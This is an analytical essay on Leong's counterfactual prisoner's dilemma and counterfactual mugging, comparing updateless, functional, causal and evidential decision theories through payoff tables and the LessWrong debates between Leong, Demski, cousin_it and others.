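# The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma as an argument for updateless decision theory

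## Why is it hard to justify paying in counterfactual mugging?

Counterfactual mugging is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose given what it believes and wants. Vladimir Nesov posted it in March 2009 on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. After flipping a coin, a perfect predictor asks you for money and gives you nothing back, but there is a serious argument that you should pay. Chris Leong published a symmetric variant, the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, on the same forum in December 2019 and offered it as a reason for paying in Nesov's problem. People wanted such a reason because paying clearly looks right before the coin lands but foolish afterwards.

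### Nesov's problem

The predictor in these thought experiments, Omega, never errs or lies. In Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), Omega tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks you for $100. If it had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, provided you are the sort of agent that hands over $100 on tails. Omega knows whether you are because it can work out what you would do.

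| What you do on tails | If heads | If tails | Value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The last column gives the expected value, which for someone who pays is 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. Before the toss, it is therefore much better to be someone who pays. After the toss, you know the coin fell tails, so you can no longer win the $10,000. Paying now leaves you $100 poorer, while refusing leaves you where you were.

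Nesov rules out the easy justifications for paying. You first hear of the game after the coin has landed, so you could not have signed a contract beforehand to forfeit $1,000 to a third party if you refused Omega. Such a contract would have made paying cheaper than refusing on tails. You also have no reputation to protect, because you will never meet Omega again. For readers who believe in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, Nesov adds that the coin gives the same result in nearly all the worlds, so there is no large population of real copies of you collecting $10,000.

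In what follows, Omega always asks for payment when the coin lands tails. Writers on the problem differ on which side they use, but the choice doesn't affect the argument. Wei Dai, whose theory comes up below, has Omega ask on heads. Leong quotes the tails version, but a few lines later describes the agent facing the request as knowing that the coin came up heads.

### Updating, policies and the main theories

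A person who refuses to pay is reasoning *updatefully*. After seeing tails, they count only the outcomes in the tails branch. A branch is one way the coin could have landed, along with everything that follows from it. An *updateless* agent instead follows the policy that was best given what it knew before the observation. A policy is a rule that fixes an act for each possible observation, such as "pay on heads, refuse on tails". Omega asks for payment only on tails here, so there are only two policies to compare, shown in the two rows of the table.

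Philosophers mostly argue about two theories, causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT). Under CDT, one should choose the act with the best causal effects, and under EDT, the act that would be the best news about the outcome. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, makes the same distinction between an option's causal and evidential connections to what might happen. The difference hardly matters in counterfactual mugging, because followers of both theories refuse to pay on tails. Paying causes no gain, and since they already know how the coin fell, it is not evidence of a gain either. If asked before the toss, though, they would see the value of agreeing to pay. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* classes this as dynamic inconsistency, meaning that the agent approves a plan in advance and drops it when the time comes.

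Under functional decision theory (FDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed, an agent chooses as if it were fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. *On Functional Decision Theory* calls FDT's recommendations in several standard cases "insane". What an FDT agent does when Omega asks for payment depends on whether it first updates on having seen tails.

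Wei Dai's theory, which is older than FDT, doesn't leave this question open, because it does no explicit updating. In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), which did not yet use the name "updateless decision theory" (UDT), the agent is a program that knows its own source code. When it receives an input, it works out what would follow from each output its code could return on that input, in every world-program it has preferences about. It never sets the probability of the other branch to zero. Wei Dai writes counterfactual mugging as a short program in which the agent starts with $100. An agent that pays ends with $0 in one branch and $10,100 in the other, an average of $5,050. This is the same $4,950 advantage over an agent that refuses, which ends with $100 in both branches.

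A later version of the theory picks the whole policy at once. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the formula. For every mapping *f* from inputs to outputs, the agent computes

EU(*f*) = Σ *M*(*f*, *E*) × *U*(*E*),

where the sum runs over possible histories *E*, *U*(*E*) is how much the agent values a history, and *M*(*f*, *E*) is the weight it gives that history if it adopts *f*. It does this before any input arrives. When the input comes, the agent looks up what the winning mapping assigns to it. Seeing tails therefore selects an entry in a table already drawn up, and cannot change the table, which is why *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) can dismiss the news that Omega has shown up as making no difference.

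Whether paying is the better policy depends on the agent's prior, the probabilities it starts with. A commenter on Nesov's post imagined a second predictor, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If the agent will meet No-mega with probability *p* and otherwise meet Omega, a policy of paying Omega is worth (1 − *p*) × $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth *p* × $10,000, so paying is better only when *p* is below about 0.33. Omega's presence is given in Nesov's problem, so this does not change the original calculation. But the $4,950 was calculated from a particular prior, and an agent with a different prior would get a different number.

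### Who gets the money

Updateless reasoning is easier to accept in Newcomb's problem, the older puzzle from which most of this literature descends. A predictor sets out two boxes. The open box holds $1,000. The closed box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. Under CDT you take both, since your choice can no longer causally affect the contents, and you get $1,000. Under EDT, FDT or UDT you take only the closed box and get $1,000,000. One can dispute the reasoning, but it leaves you richer.

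The person who pays Omega on tails gets nothing in return. In the LessWrong post *Two Types of Updatelessness*, decision theorist Abram Demski distinguishes *all-upside* cases, where updateless choice benefits the agent who makes it in its actual situation, from *mixed-upside* cases, where the gain goes to a possible self in a branch the agent no longer believes in when it decides. LessWrong's entry on counterfactual mugging classifies it as a mixed-upside case, unlike Newcomb's problem. Demski adds that the claim that updateless choice has higher expected value in mixed-upside cases is "quite subjective", since it depends entirely on the prior.

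One reader objected that the gains go to different possible selves in both classes. On this view, the classes differ because some choices in one rule out the situation the chooser seems to be in, whereas in counterfactual mugging the person who sees tails exists whatever they choose. That may well be the better analysis, but it doesn't make paying easier to justify to the person who sees tails, who still exists afterwards and has lost $100.

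### Leong's question

According to LessWrong's entry, people generally agree that an agent who can pre-commit to paying should do so, and disagree only about an agent who did not pre-commit. Leong asked the forum about this second case on 17 December 2019. He leaned towards paying but thought it harder to justify than people supposed, and asked why anyone should act on a pre-commitment they never made. He added that it doesn't help to repeat that a refuser would have missed $10,000 had the coin landed heads, because the refuser agrees and thinks it irrelevant.

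Leong argued that appeals to pre-commitment work in Newcomb's problem for a reason that doesn't apply to counterfactual mugging. In Newcomb's problem, if you act as though you had committed to taking one box, you discover that you were in effect committed all along, and you get the million. In counterfactual mugging, once the coin has landed tails, you would rather turn out to have made no commitment, and if you refuse to pay, you turn out to have made none. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* proposes a "generalized precommitment" that covers unforeseen cases, which would handle every mugging that came after you adopted it. It doesn't help Leong's agent, who had made no such commitment before Omega asked for the money.

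You might pay the $100 because you care about your counterfactual selves. Leong doubted that there is anything there to care about if counterfactuals are part of our map of the world and not the world itself. His second objection is harder to answer. Even if other branches are real, an agent could be indifferent to them, just as an agent could enjoy being hit on the head with a hammer, and it is unclear what mistake the indifferent agent is making. One commenter replied that caring about other branches is part of UDT, and that Leong was asking its defenders to argue for the theory while assuming one of its premises is false. This is a fair description of UDT, but it means that the theory gives an agent without that concern no reason to pay.

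Leong also considered an answer from the LessWrong user cousin_it, who prefers to ask which decision theory we would program into an AI that others might copy or whose code they might inspect. A designer working before the toss should obviously build an AI that pays. Leong granted that his own question might have no bearing on building AI, but he still wanted an answer, partly because someone could have set up a mugging before the AI existed, and partly because the question might clarify what a decision is. The designer's reasons also depend on heads still being possible, and the agent in front of Omega already knows that the coin didn't land heads.

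The last possible justification for paying is doubt about one's own analysis. Leong remarked that even a 1/50 chance of being wrong to refuse is enough to make you pay. He is right by a narrow margin. If the $4,950 valuation is correct with probability 0.02 and the −$100 valuation with probability 0.98, paying is worth $99 − $98, or one dollar. Leong thought this was good practical advice for anyone who really met Omega, but it doesn't answer his question, because it is a way to act sensibly without knowing which valuation is correct.

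### The dispute over circularity

The fullest defence of paying came from a respondent who is almost certainly Demski, since he recalls saying that all games are iterated games in logical time, as the title of *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (abramdemski, 2018) claims. Demski likes the pre-commitment argument and thinks Leong misses its point. He sees decision theory as thinking we do ahead of time to help us decide later. If you would want to bind yourself in advance against a way of deciding, that counts against it. For example, it is fine to set out for the grocery store and turn back on learning that it is closed, but it would be odd to hold beforehand that you should go even if it is closed, and then go home on hearing that it is. An agent following CDT does the odd thing with Omega, because it wants its later self to pay on tails, but its later self will not.

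Leong accepted all of this as advice about future muggings, but he was asking about a mugging you already face. He gave a more extreme example, in which Omega wants to cut off your hand and would have saved your life if the coin had landed heads. He asked whether you would give up the hand because of a commitment you would have made but didn't. Demski thought it could still be a good trade, since your life might have been at stake. But he conceded that an agent that has to learn how to reason may refuse a few muggings before it learns better, and that any behaviour is reasonable in a pure one-shot case with no prior learning. To Leong, who had been asking about a single mugging from the start, this seemed to permit refusing.

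Demski and Leong could not agree on whether the heads branch should count once you know you are not in it. Demski said that updateless reasoning does better on average. Leong answered that this average includes the heads branch, so arguing from it assumes that the branch counts. Demski replied that Leong was the one begging the question, because knowing you are not in the heads branch is a reason to ignore it only if you already reason updatefully. Leong partly conceded. He had taken focusing on the actual branch as the default, where an ordinary person starts, and admitted that he had no first-principles argument for it.

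Demski tried to break the symmetry by pointing out that everyone in the discussion was still thinking ahead, since nobody there had met Omega. The problem as stated, Demski argued, includes both results of the toss, and without heads it would be a different problem, in which a stranger asks for $100 out of the blue. Demski also said that the role of thinking about decision theory now is to guide what one's future self does. Leong called this last claim an attempt at "proof-by-definition". In reply to the point about the toss, he said that the problem needs heads only as something that could have happened, and that it is not clear this has any bearing on the choice. By this stage the two agreed that one should reason updatelessly, and were arguing only about why.

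Both accusations of circularity seem correct. Without the heads term, the $4,950 becomes −$100, so the average gives no reason to pay to someone who doubts that heads should count. But leaving that term out also requires a principle, because the fact that the coin fell tails doesn't by itself imply that only tails outcomes matter to what you should do. Demski's appeal to thinking ahead gives anyone who hasn't yet met Omega a good reason to become a person who pays, but it gives no such reason to Leong's agent, who can agree with all of it, regret not having been built differently, and still keep the $100. Changing that agent's mind would require a case in which refusing costs it money in the branch it is actually in. Counterfactual mugging is not such a case, but the symmetric version is, and it first came up in the comments under Leong's question.

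## What is the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, and how does it argue for updatelessness?

The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma is counterfactual mugging without the difference between heads and tails. Omega asks you for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and may reward you whichever way it lands. The events come in this order:

1. Omega tosses a coin and tells you the result.
2. Omega asks you for $100, and you pay or refuse.
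3. Omega gives you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid had the coin landed the other way.

In Leong's version, the coin landed heads, so the reward depends on what you would have done on tails. LessWrong's entry *Counterfactual Mugging* keeps an earlier wording, in which Omega predicts whether you would have paid if the coin had come up tails "and you were told it was tails". The extra words make it clear that Omega is predicting how you would respond to being told that the coin landed tails.

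The problem came out of the discussion under Leong's question. When Leong pressed his point about agents indifferent to their counterfactual selves, cousin_it replied with "a kind of symmetric counterfactual mugging", and Leong answered that he had stumbled on the same argument that morning. cousin_it didn't remember seeing it before and didn't plan to write it up, so Leong did, in a post of 21 December 2019 that credits them both. Leong later found that part of the text was missing, apparently deleted by accident, and that no earlier version survived, but he believed the most important parts were still there.

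### The payoffs

With two possible results and two possible acts, there are four policies.

| Policy | If heads | If tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on heads, pay on tails | $9,900 | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay on heads, refuse on tails | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Refuse on heads, pay on tails | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse on heads, refuse on tails | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Someone who pays only on heads, for example, loses $100 if the coin lands heads, because they pay but get no reward, as they would have refused on tails. If it lands tails, they pay nothing and receive $10,000, because they would have paid on heads.

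The third row has the same payoffs as paying in Nesov's counterfactual mugging, and the second row has those payoffs with heads and tails swapped. The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma in effect combines these two muggings using a single coin flip. Paying in only one of them is a gamble, but paying in both earns $9,900 however the coin lands.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by being selfish, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both are selfish than if neither is. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) gives an example in which Alice and Sue have each authorised a payment of $1 million to the other. Each can independently replace her payment with $1,000 for herself. This makes her $1,000 better off, whatever the other does, but if both do it, each gets $1,000 instead of $1 million.

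The players are the you who sees heads and the you who sees tails. Suppose the coin landed heads, and what you would have done on tails is fixed. If you would have paid on tails, you get $9,900 by paying now and $10,000 by refusing. If you would have refused, you lose $100 by paying now and nothing by refusing. Refusing saves you $100 in both cases, and the same is true if the coin landed tails. But if both selves refuse, each gets $0, whereas each would get $9,900 if both paid. *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the same order of payoffs for the standard game. From best to worst, the outcomes for a player are defecting while the other cooperates ($10,000), mutual cooperation ($9,900), mutual defection ($0) and cooperating while the other defects (−$100).

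Leong stressed that this differs from playing against an exact clone, where you have a selfish reason to cooperate because your clone will do whatever you do. Here your other self sees a different coin result, so in his view the version of you that sees heads could cooperate while the version that sees tails defects. If your other self is selfish, you can't persuade it to cooperate.

### Two difficulties with the set-up

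One reader of Leong's post assumed that the toss had a losing side, as in counterfactual mugging. On that reading, you get $10,000 if you win, and if you lose, Omega asks for $100 and rewards you for paying. Someone who pays gets $10,000 or $9,900, an average of $9,950, and someone who refuses gets $10,000 or nothing, an average of $5,000. Paying is still better, but a refuser who wins the toss gets as much as a payer who wins, and only the loser has a decision to make, so there is no dilemma between two selves. Leong replied that neither result is the losing one, and edited the post to make this clearer.

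Another reader wondered how Omega constructs the branch that didn't happen. If physics is deterministic and the coin was bound to land heads, a branch in which it lands tails must differ from reality in some other way, such as having different starting conditions, different laws, or a coin that gains extra spin without a cause. Someone who saw the coin gain that spin would know they were in Omega's counterfactual. They could pay there, refuse in reality and collect the full $10,000. The table leaves out this strategy because it lists only policies that depend on how the coin landed, and this one also depends on which branch is real.

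Leong's answer was to assume that Omega tosses the coin out of your sight. Then you know only what Omega tells you about the coin, and you can't distinguish a real report from an imagined one. This seems to be enough, because the reader had already accepted that you should pay if you can't tell which branch you are in.

### From the payoffs to policies

Leong did not number the steps of his argument, but it can be set out like this:

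1. An agent that counts only its own branch refuses on heads and refuses on tails. This needs the premise that the agent treats its other self's choice as fixed. Given that premise, it is arithmetic that refusing saves $100.
2. The agent therefore gets $0 however the coin lands, while an agent that pays on both results gets $9,900. This is arithmetic.
3. So it is a mistake to evaluate single actions. This needs the premise that a way of choosing is faulty if it leaves you poorer by its own measure, and that evaluating single actions is the source of the fault.
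4. So one should evaluate policies. This needs the premise that no workable position lies in between.
5. Judged as a policy, paying in counterfactual mugging is also right. The $4,950 is arithmetic, but one has to accept that the time to judge a policy is before the toss.

In counterfactual mugging, someone who refuses on tails ends up $100 richer than someone who pays, but in the symmetric problem the refuser gets $0 and the payer gets $9,900 whichever way the coin lands. The refuser can therefore see that the payer does better without considering the other branch. cousin_it could not think of any case where an agent that doesn't care about its counterfactual selves is certain to get more than one that does. In a discussion under the post *Decision Theory is multifaceted*, Leong said he had been quite sceptical of paying in counterfactual mugging until he found this problem, and pointed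 out that the gain is guaranteed, not just expected. The gain would be the same with a biased coin, so we can show that paying on both heads and tails beats refusing on both without arguing about the agent's prior.

The other person in that discussion asked why an agent that has seen heads can't refuse to pay now, be someone who would have paid on tails, and get $10,000. Of the four policies, this one earns the most on heads. Leong replied that if an agent adopts it before the toss, it will work only half the time. He added that an agent that waits for the result and then refuses would also have refused on the other result, so it gets $0. The other person still found it unclear why an agent has to settle on a policy at the beginning, and Leong eventually ended the exchange.

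Leong seems to be right about any agent that refuses because it counts only its own branch, since that reason applies equally on tails. The exchange also shows that evaluating policies isn't enough if the agent updates first. After seeing heads, such an agent would pick "refuse on heads, pay on tails", and after seeing tails it would pick the opposite, so it would refuse every time and get nothing. Before the toss, paying on both results is the best of the four policies unless the agent is already about 99% sure how the coin will land. Leong also writes that once you have seen tails, a decision about heads can no longer affect the prediction.

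Another commenter compared Leong's lesson to the law, where someone with a policy of never stealing does better than someone who steals whenever it looks safe, because the thief eventually gets caught. A reply pointed out that the thief does worse only if he miscalculates the expected utility. The agent that refuses Omega whichever way the coin lands makes no such error. Each refusal saves $100 with the other choice held fixed, so Leong blamed evaluating actions one at a time. He saw a similar lesson in blackmail problems, because you want to be the kind of agent that doesn't face blackmail in the first place.

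### Is there a position in between?

One could keep evaluating single actions but make an exception for cases like the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma. Leong called this an "unprincipled fudge", but didn't claim to have a solid argument against it. An agent with this exception gets its $9,900 and can still refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging, so his objection is to the theory's inelegance, not to how much money the agent makes.

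A commenter sketched a different compromise, in which an agent gives some weight to branches that didn't happen, but less than it gives its own. The argument against this one is stronger. Suppose the agent gives the other branch half weight, and Omega asks for $6,000 instead of $100. On heads, paying costs the agent $6,000 and earns its other self $10,000, which the agent counts as $5,000. So it refuses, and it refuses on tails for the same reason. It gets nothing, while an agent that would pay on either result makes $4,000. For any weight below one, Omega can choose a price that produces the same failure.

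Even if one should evaluate policies, Leong needed a further step to show that one should pay in counterfactual mugging. He wrote that once you take the updateless perspective, the symmetry of the coin makes paying the natural choice, provided you have a reasonable attitude to risk. Your attitude to risk matters because paying Nesov's Omega can lose you $100, whereas paying on both results in the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma cannot. Leong agreed in the comments that someone who pays in his problem isn't necessarily committed to paying in Nesov's. He claimed only to have defeated the strongest objection to paying, which is that one should consider only branches consistent with what one knows.

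cousin_it also tried to produce a guaranteed gain in counterfactual mugging itself. Suppose you can bet on Omega's coin at even odds beforehand. If you are going to pay Omega on tails, you bet $5,050 on tails. On heads you lose the bet and get $10,000 from Omega, and on tails you win the bet and pay Omega $100, so you make $4,950 either way. Someone who refuses Omega can't match this on both results, whatever they bet. Leong objected that nobody warns you about the mugging in advance, and that if someone did, you could simply pre-commit. This objection seems to succeed, because the bet is available only to someone who could also pre-commit.

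### How much does the argument assume?

Leong told Demski that the problem mattered because its result is mathematical and rests on few assumptions. He accepted that people still have to interpret the result, but found it hard to see how any interpretation could make updateful reasoning fully succeed on its own terms. This describes the payoff table fairly, but it is less accurate about the claim that an agent that counts only its own branch will refuse to pay whichever way the coin lands, because that claim depends on the agent treating its two possible choices as independent.

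Leong treats the two selves' choices as independent because the selves observe different things. In *FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma*, loops (2026) makes a similar assumption about a thousand identical agents who differ only in the serial numbers they see, suggesting that a version of FDT that evaluates single actions would treat their decisions as independent because of that difference. But when Leong restated his problem in *Applying the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma to Logical Uncertainty* in September 2020, a commenter objected that the $0 follows only under classical CDT, because an EDT agent that sees its two choices as correlated would pay. Leong conceded that he should perhaps have been more careful about what he was comparing.

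## Can an agent that cares only about its own branch still pay?

An agent that counts only its own branch has a selfish reason to pay in the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma if its choices on heads and tails are correlated, as a commenter argued under Leong's December 2019 post. Suppose the coin landed heads. Omega has predicted what you would have done on tails, and you decide in much the same way on either result. So if you pay, Omega will have predicted that you would have paid on tails, and you get $10,000 in your actual branch. The commenter called this *logical causation*, meaning that a prediction supposedly depends on a choice because both come from the same decision procedure. On this view the problem is equivalent to Newcomb's, where taking only the closed box is correlated with finding a million dollars in it.

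The same person can refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging, where the only reason to pay is to benefit the self who sees heads. The commenter concluded that Leong's problem gives us no reason to switch from evaluating actions to evaluating policies. You can keep evaluating single actions, as long as you have a good theory of which of your actions go with which others. You have to consider what you would have done on tails, but only to work out what you will receive on heads, so you needn't care about the self who sees tails.

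### Twins in different rooms

Leong treated the two choices as independent because one self hears "heads" and the other hears "tails". The commenter replied with an example of twins, exact copies of each other, who play a prisoner's dilemma from separate rooms, one with green walls and one with blue. We should still expect both twins to cooperate or both to defect, because the colour of the walls doesn't affect the decision. The commenter thought the result of the coin flip didn't affect it either.

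In a separate debate about functional decision theory, another LessWrong user gave a more exact reason to expect twins in a red room and a blue room to make the same choice. If we take a complete record of the computation by which the twin in the red room decides to cooperate, and swap "red" and "blue" throughout, we get a valid record of the same procedure running in the blue room, so the other twin cooperates too. Leong's problem is symmetric, so we can swap "heads" and "tails" in the same way. This works only if the procedure has no built-in preference for one of the labels, but an agent that refuses because it counts only its own branch has no such preference.

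Participants in another LessWrong thread discussed a very similar game, in which you play a prisoner's dilemma against the version of you that saw the other side of Omega's coin. One participant expected timeless decision theory (TDT), Yudkowsky's forerunner of FDT, to recommend defecting, since a TDT agent also refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging. Someone replied that a TDT agent would cooperate, because its decision procedure also determines what its counterfactual self does, and Omega's real prediction depends on what that self does. The first participant accepted the correction. If this is right, TDT already pays in Leong's problem while refusing to pay in Nesov's.

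It is less clear that FDT gives the same answer. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* describes a prisoner's dilemma between twins in which one learns that it is a guard and the other that it is an inmate. The guard's payoff is always one unit higher. If both cooperate, the inmate gets 3 and the guard gets 4. If both defect, the inmate gets −1 and the guard gets 0. In Yudkowsky and Soares's published formalisation, an FDT agent considers what would follow if FDT gave a different recommendation to agents with exactly its own observations. The guard therefore holds the inmate's choice fixed and defects, and the inmate does the same. Adding a common source for the two recommendations to the diagram doesn't change this, because the agent intervenes on its own recommendation, which cuts that recommendation's connection to the source.

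Hearing "heads" and hearing "tails" are also different observations, so under the published formalisation Leong's two selves would treat each other's choices as fixed, as he assumed. A reader, Menotim, pointed out that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that chooses policies, which avoids the problem. But this does little to help someone who defends choosing single actions, since Leong also recommends choosing policies.

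Even the plain twin case is in dispute. SMK (2022), in *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma*, argued that FDT agents defect there too. Charlie Steiner replied that this takes the supposed rules for such diagrams too seriously, because we include an agent's reasoning in a diagram to get a good practical model of what happens when it decides. Steiner's view seems sensible, and it favours linking the choices on heads and tails, since someone who pays on one result will usually pay on the other. But it leaves logical causation without an exact rule for when two choices are linked.

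### How strong must the link be?

An evidential agent needs only a view about how well its two choices match, not a theory of logical causation. Someone pointed this out to Leong under his original question, before he had written up the problem, and he heard it again in 2020. A commenter under *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma*, Leong's 2026 version, explained the match by a common cause. The way you decide produces both your choice and Omega's prediction, so each is good evidence about the other even though your choice doesn't cause the prediction.

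None of these commenters calculated how good the evidence has to be. Suppose the coin landed heads. Let *p* be the probability that you would have paid on tails, given that you pay now, and let *q* be the probability that you would have paid on tails, given that you refuse now. Paying is worth $10,000 × *p* − $100, and refusing is worth $10,000 × *q*. You should therefore pay if

*p* − *q* > 100/10,000 = 0.01,

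that is, if paying raises the probability that your other self pays by more than one percentage point. The difference *p* − *q* measures the strength of the link between the choices.

| *p* | *q* | Value of paying | Value of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | $4,900 | $5,000 |
| 51% | 49% | $5,000 | $4,900 |
| 90% | 10% | $8,900 | $1,000 |
| 100% | 0% | $9,900 | $0 |

The top row is Leong's case, where the choices are independent. Paying becomes better even if choosing to pay on heads makes it only two percentage points more likely that the agent would pay on tails, and for most people the link is surely stronger than that. This agent is fully updateful, so it gives the tails branch probability zero, and it doesn't care what happens there, but it still pays and collects $9,900.

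In counterfactual mugging, an agent that cares only about its own branch has no reason to pay, even if Omega predicts it perfectly. Omega gives the reward only if the coin lands heads, and the agent has seen tails. Paying is therefore worth −$100 to the agent, whatever *p* and *q* are.

In answering Leong's original question, Demski mentioned a possible way around this. You might be unsure whether you are the real person or a simulation that Omega is running to make its prediction. If you are the simulation, the real coin may have landed heads, in which case paying gets the real you $10,000. If you would care about the real you's money even as a simulation, you should pay once you think there is more than about a 1% chance that you are in this position. This could be a good reason to pay, but it depends on your doubting that the coin landed tails. It gives no reason to someone who is sure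 of the result, or who cares only about whichever copy they are.

The commenter who raised EDT in 2020 also predicted that someone who paid in Leong's problem but refused in Nesov's would say that paying in Leong's is guaranteed to be better even in their own branch. Such a person hasn't necessarily accepted any reason to consider other branches for their own sake.

### Principle F

Leong had trouble answering the correlation objection, so he tried to state his argument more precisely. He turned the usual reason for refusing to pay Nesov's Omega into a rule he called Principle F. Under this rule, if you know a fact before you decide, that fact must hold in every option you compare.

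When the coin lands heads in the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, Principle F holds that result fixed across all your options. But it doesn't settle whether your choice on tails should also be held fixed, because you don't yet know what that choice would have been. To derive a refusal to pay, Leong also had to assume that your choices on heads and tails are independent, as he acknowledged.

The commenter also objected to Principle F, using a problem called Parfit's hitchhiker. You are stranded in the desert, and a driver who can predict your actions will take you to town only if you will pay on arrival. Once in town, you know that the driver picked you up. Under Principle F you hold this fixed and refuse to pay, but then the driver would have left you in the desert. The commenter argued that Principle F ignores the difference between facts that your decision logically causes and facts that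 it doesn't. Your decision logically causes the driver to pick you up, but not how Omega's coin falls.

One can amend Principle F to hold known facts fixed unless they depend on the agent's decision. An agent that follows the amended rule pays the driver, pays in Leong's problem if it regards its choices as linked, and refuses in counterfactual mugging. These answers are consistent, and anyone who wants to reach Leong's conclusion would have to find something wrong with them.

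Leong defended independence by suggesting that we leave out what an agent knows about its own way of deciding. An agent that knows it always maximises utility could usually work out which option it would take, which would rule out every other option and leave nothing to compare. Erasing this self-knowledge lets us imagine an agent that pays on heads and refuses on tails, or the reverse. Leong added that he was still somewhat confused.

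Leong's reason supports erasing less knowledge than he wanted to erase. To compare options, you have to be ignorant of which act you will choose, but you can know that your acts on heads and tails will match. If that is all you know, you can still compare paying on both results with refusing on both. Leong later agreed that an agent could plausibly know that it will do the same thing on either result without knowing what that will be. For such an agent, he wrote, the prediction does depend on the choice, so paying brings the $10,000. He told the commenter, "you are correct", and proposed a repair.

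### The $200 version

To repair the problem, Leong made the amounts unequal, so that Omega asks for $100 on heads and $200 on tails. A consistent agent might then pay only the smaller sum, so knowing that you would pay on heads no longer guarantees that you would pay on tails. Leong suspected that an agent facing this version would have to consider whole strategies.

The change blocks the argument from swapped labels, because exchanging "heads" and "tails" in a record of someone deciding about $100 doesn't produce a record of someone deciding about $200. But an evidential agent doesn't need its choices to match exactly. It still pays on heads if the link is stronger than one percentage point, and on tails if the link is stronger than two (200/10,000). Almost anyone who would give up $100 for $10,000 would also give up $200, so the link should remain far above either figure. The change affects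 the behaviour only of an agent whose link is between one and two points.

Leong's argument would have been stronger if he had raised the price much further. Suppose that Omega asks for $9,950 on either result, and that the strength of your link is 0.99. Paying raises your expected reward by $9,900, which is less than the price, so you refuse on either result and end up with nothing, while someone who always pays makes $50. Omega can find such a price for any link that is less than perfect, so an updateful evidential agent can fail by its own standard. But with a link of 0.99 the agent misses out on at most $100, and this possible loss shrinks to nothing as the link approaches 1. A CDT agent loses the whole $9,900 in the original problem.

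### Refusing here and paying there

*Decision Theory is multifaceted* suggested to Leong that an agent could refuse on heads but be someone who would have paid on tails. If the two choices are independent, this plan might seem even better than paying. Leong answered that an agent that refuses on one result refuses on both.

Leong's replies seem inconsistent. He wanted to keep the choices separate when a commenter argued that paying on heads is evidence of paying on tails, but he insisted that the choices go together when someone wanted to refuse on heads and pay on tails.

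He can reasonably reply that he is comparing whole theories. Whichever result a CDT agent hears, it treats the choice it would make after the other result as fixed and refuses to pay. The agent treats the two choices as independent when it reasons on each occasion, but we find that they match when we look at both. Critics of CDT argue in the same way about twins in a prisoner's dilemma. Each twin takes the other's choice as given, so both defect and both do badly.

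But an agent, like a theorist, can know that its two choices will match, if it knows that it decides in the same way whatever the coin shows. An EDT agent with this knowledge pays. A CDT agent doesn't, because paying doesn't *cause* Omega to have made a favourable prediction. So Leong's defence is consistent, but it limits his argument to updateful agents that ignore this kind of evidence.

Independence doesn't help the person who hopes for $10,000 either. If your choice on tails is independent of what you do on heads, then nothing you decide after hearing "heads" can affect whether you would have paid on tails. The post's author suggested that Omega would recognise your intention and reward it, but Omega predicts what you would have done on hearing "tails", and you would not have formed that intention then.

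The author had a more general worry about judging policies "from the start", because it is unclear whether the start is the moment of decision, the agent's first conscious moment or the beginning of space-time. This is a real difficulty for counterfactual mugging, but it matters much less when comparing always paying with always refusing in Leong's problem. Always paying is better whether the coin lands heads or tails, so it is the better policy from any starting point, including after the toss.

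### Paying only when every branch gains

Leong saw no obvious position between counting only your own branch and averaging over all of them. The commenter who suggested giving other branches a reduced weight outlined one, without arguing for it. The proposal treats history as a tree in which you give full weight to your present position and everything that can follow from it. Earlier points on your branch get weights of *r*, *r*², *r*³ and so on as you go back, for some *r* between 0 and 1, and anything that split off at one of those points gets the same weight as that point.

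Reduced weights fail in Leong's problem when Omega raises the price enough, and they also give odd results in counterfactual mugging. You pay Nesov's Omega if the heads branch has a weight above 1%, since the $10,000 reward then counts for more than $100. Suppose *r* is one half. If the toss was one step back in the tree, the reward counts as $5,000 and you pay. If it was seven steps back, the reward counts as about $78 and you refuse. Whether you pay therefore depends on how many times history has branched since the toss, which has no obvious relevance to whether you should.

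Demski had described a more promising middle position in 2018. In *Two Types of Updatelessness*, he wrote that a theory can handle all-upside cases without handling mixed-upside ones, and gave asymptotic decision theory as an example. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* describes this proposal, which uses logical inductors (algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements), and leaves some basic questions about its performance open. Demski thought separate mechanisms might be best for the two kinds of case. In all-upside cases an agent only has to recognise the better strategy, whereas mixed-upside cases require trade-offs.

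A much simpler rule gives this pattern. You do what an updateful CDT agent would do on each result, unless another policy leaves you better off on every result. In the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, that agent gets $0 on both results and always paying earns $9,900 on both, so you pay. Refusing on heads and paying on tails fails the test because it loses $100 on tails. Paying in counterfactual mugging fails for the same reason, so you refuse Nesov's Omega.

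Leong's charge of "unprincipled fudge" doesn't apply to this rule, because it follows a clear principle of never accepting a loss on one result for the sake of a gain on another. An agent following the rule could agree with Leong that we should evaluate policies and still keep its $100 in counterfactual mugging.

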